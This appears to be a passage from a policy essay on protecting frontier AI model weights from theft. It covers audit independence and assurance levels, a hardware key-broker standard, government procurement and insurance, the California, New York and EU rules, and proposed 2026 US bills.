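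A passed audit is weak evidence of compliance if the company can hide failed ones. In the earlier example of an assurance game, a developer needed to be 75 percent confident that its rival complied. Suppose the developer starts at 50 percent, a compliant rival always passes its audit, and a careless one passes one time in five. A pass then raises the developer's confidence to 83 percent, which is enough. But if a careless rival can hire three independent auditors and publish only the best result, its chance of a pass rises to 49 percent. A pass then raises the developer's confidence only to 67 percent, so it defects.

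Auditors need to be free to report publicly that a company failed, refused access or ended the contract early. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Publishing an unfixed weakness would help thieves, so the auditor should be able to take it to the board instead and, if the board does nothing, to the government.

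Current audits are also better at finding mistakes than deception. Brundage and colleagues grade audits from AAL-1, which takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company provides, to AAL-4, which could rule out deliberate deception. In January 2026 they knew of only a few early examples of AAL-1. They expected AAL-2, which takes months and includes internal documents and wider staff interviews, to become possible by the middle of the year, and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Audits at the lower levels could help developers in an assurance game, who mostly need to rule out honest lapses. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer has a reason to deceive its auditor, and lower-level audits would probably miss the deception.

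Private firms or government institutes could do the audits. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under a supervisory body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, because most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute has the experts, but the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap in British regulation. Private auditors are less independent, because the companies they judge usually pay them. The collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed that this arrangement can fail badly in accounting. If the signatories of a pledge paid into a common fund and an outside body assigned the auditors, no company could pressure its auditor by threatening to hire another.

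### Hardware that checks before it unlocks

Auditors check only periodically, but hardware can run a check every time someone loads a model. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for weights that leave the developer's servers, for example because a customer insists on running the model on its own machines.

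*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a procedure in which the weights stay encrypted and a separate service, the key broker, controls the key. A machine that wants to load the model asks the broker for a single-use challenge. Its processor (and its AI chip, if the developer requires that) answers with signed evidence that combines the challenge with a fingerprint of the software running on the machine. The broker checks that the signature is valid, that nobody has revoked the certificates behind it, and that the evidence is fresh. It sends the key only if everything matches the developer's conditions, and in a form that only that software on that machine can open. The developer can also withdraw access later.

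OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration proves much less, because it runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. More fundamentally, the broker can't tell a genuine chip's signature from one forged by an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

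Even a perfect version of the standard would give rivals evidence only about the copies of a model that it controls. A developer has the unencrypted weights during training and could leave a copy on an old server while every registered copy passed its check, so an auditor would still have to look for unregistered copies. The standard also doesn't penalize the developer, though a customer who breaks the conditions loses the use of the model.

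### Customers, suppliers and insurers

A large customer can demand information from a developer and buy elsewhere if the developer refuses. US federal agencies already require cloud services to meet the FedRAMP security standard. But FedRAMP covers the service an agency uses, so it doesn't cover unreleased models if the developer keeps them on separate machines. Brundage and colleagues propose making frontier audits a condition of government purchasing, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence.

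The pressure this creates depends on how much governments buy. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal from November. Google reportedly spent about as much on training Gemini Ultra alone.

Developers need chips and electricity more than they need any one customer, but no US rule makes a domestic developer's access to either depend on how well it protects its weights. The Biden administration came closest in January 2025, with an export rule that set security conditions for some overseas data centres. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to comply. Sen. Warner's office (2026) has proposed a similar condition for energy, under which AI data centres would lose a valuable tax break unless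 they earned a high green-building rating. Congress could tie the same tax break to a security level.

Governments can also make compliance cheaper. In *After Mythos*, the think tank IAPS recommends that the National Security Agency offer voluntary threat detection to data centres that hold frontier weights. It also recommends a small pilot to test the cost and feasibility of advanced security. The pilot would provide a measured value for at least one of the numbers invented for the game-theory examples.

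Insurers could charge careless developers more, as the nuclear utilities' insurer does with careless utilities. So far, some insurers exclude harm from AI because they can't estimate it, and Brundage and colleagues think audits would give insurers the data they lack. The data would help only with losses an insurer has to cover. If people harmed by a stolen model can't win damages from its developer, their losses won't affect the developer's premium. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed a draft bill in October 2026 to make it easier to sue AI developers. Such a law would give insurers a reason to ask about weight security if it covered harm done with stolen models.

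### What the laws require

Laws in California, New York and the European Union already address the security of model weights. The two American laws mainly require a company to publish a policy, while the European law also requires it to meet a standard.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't specify how strong this protection must be, and companies may redact details for security reasons. A theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovers a theft that hasn't hurt anyone may not have to tell the state.

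Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they know the technology best. Companies must disclose the evidence for those practices, and public bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Singer and colleagues note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

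The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers other than states, which puts the goal somewhere near RAND's SL3. Signatories must also carry out a list of measures, such as keeping a register of every device that holds weights, or use equally effective alternatives. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

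Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code by August 2025, including its chapters on transparency and copyright. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the AI Act, so it has to show compliance some other way.

| | Duty to publish a policy | Duty to reach a level | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | None beyond the company's own policy | $1 million per violation |
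| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | None beyond the company's own policy | $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Full version to the regulator, public summary where needed | "Adequate" security; under the code, enough to stop insiders and non-state attackers | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company can meet a duty to publish a framework without becoming more secure. METR (2025) released an example framework, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, with language companies can adapt. METR warned that it did not believe the document reduced risks to acceptable levels.

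The fines differ even more than the duties. California's maximum is $1 million, about half a percent of what Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train, while the EU's would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue. If California officials caught one violation in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, far too little to outweigh the gain from neglecting security.

### Bills and blueprints of 2026

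Congress has not passed a comparable law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

Some of the bills would go further than California. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a June House draft that would require large developers to publish a framework covering cybersecurity and to accept audits by federally licensed verifiers. In July, *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defined catastrophic risk to include dangers from how a developer stores a model, which could cover badly guarded weights. Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill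 would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell called for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

OpenAI's October blueprint for cybersecurity would extend security requirements beyond developers to the companies that host models, the businesses that build on them and their users. Hosting companies matter because they may hold copies of a developer's weights. The blueprint's basic requirement, that all of them secure the systems they control, doesn't specify a level of security.

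*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November, would have federal agencies sort models into levels by how dangerous they are and set the safeguards for each level, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models, and test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

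This would provide a common level of security and a check that doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill. The penalties are less complete: they appear in the part about military and intelligence AI, and apply to companies that conceal serious risks, ignore warning signs or misrepresent their systems, if harm results. A developer with no defence contracts might face no penalty for weak security, and harm from a stolen model might never be traced back to it. Six months also looks optimistic for levels above SL3, where RAND's experts disagreed about fundamentals.

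### The case against binding rules

AI's hacking ability is growing so fast that a statute listing specific security measures would soon be out of date. A legislature can instead specify the kind of attacker a developer must stop and let an agency revise the measures. Unlike a voluntary group, the agency could revise them without every company's consent.

A related objection is that the government can't enforce a standard nobody knows how to measure. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that the assessors, metrics and definitions a federal law would rely on don't exist yet. This is a good reason not to make SL4 compulsory next year, but a weaker reason to delay SL2, because experts largely agree on what SL2 requires and outside auditors could already check much of it.

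Opponents can also argue that inspection creates a new target. An inspectorate that visited every frontier developer would hold details of all their defences, so a state that broke into it would learn more than it could from any single company. Keeping the most sensitive notes on each company's premises would reduce the danger but not remove it, because inspectors would remember what they saw and a foreign intelligence service could recruit one.

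Reducing the burden on small developers can easily weaken security. The June draft exempts companies with $500 million or less in revenue, which protects start-ups, but it would also exempt a start-up with a frontier model and poor security, an attractive target for thieves. A threshold based on what a model can do would suit weight security better. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best. A small company with such a system could keep its weights with a cloud provider that already meets the required security level.

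Some critics of the present situation want a federal law mainly to replace state ones. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework should override state rules because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. This is persuasive for the technical side of weight security, because a developer can't sensibly protect the same weights under one list of requirements in California and a different list in New York. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others want a federal floor that states may exceed, and fear that Congress will trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Khan also warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal standards are ready, neither set of rules would apply in the meantime.

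Without a statute, the government may still intervene, but less predictably. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model after a dispute over how serious a vulnerability was. The Institute for Law and AI takes no side on whether the controls were wise, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers never designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. A developer that opposes binding rules to avoid government interference could therefore face orders it had no chance to prepare for.
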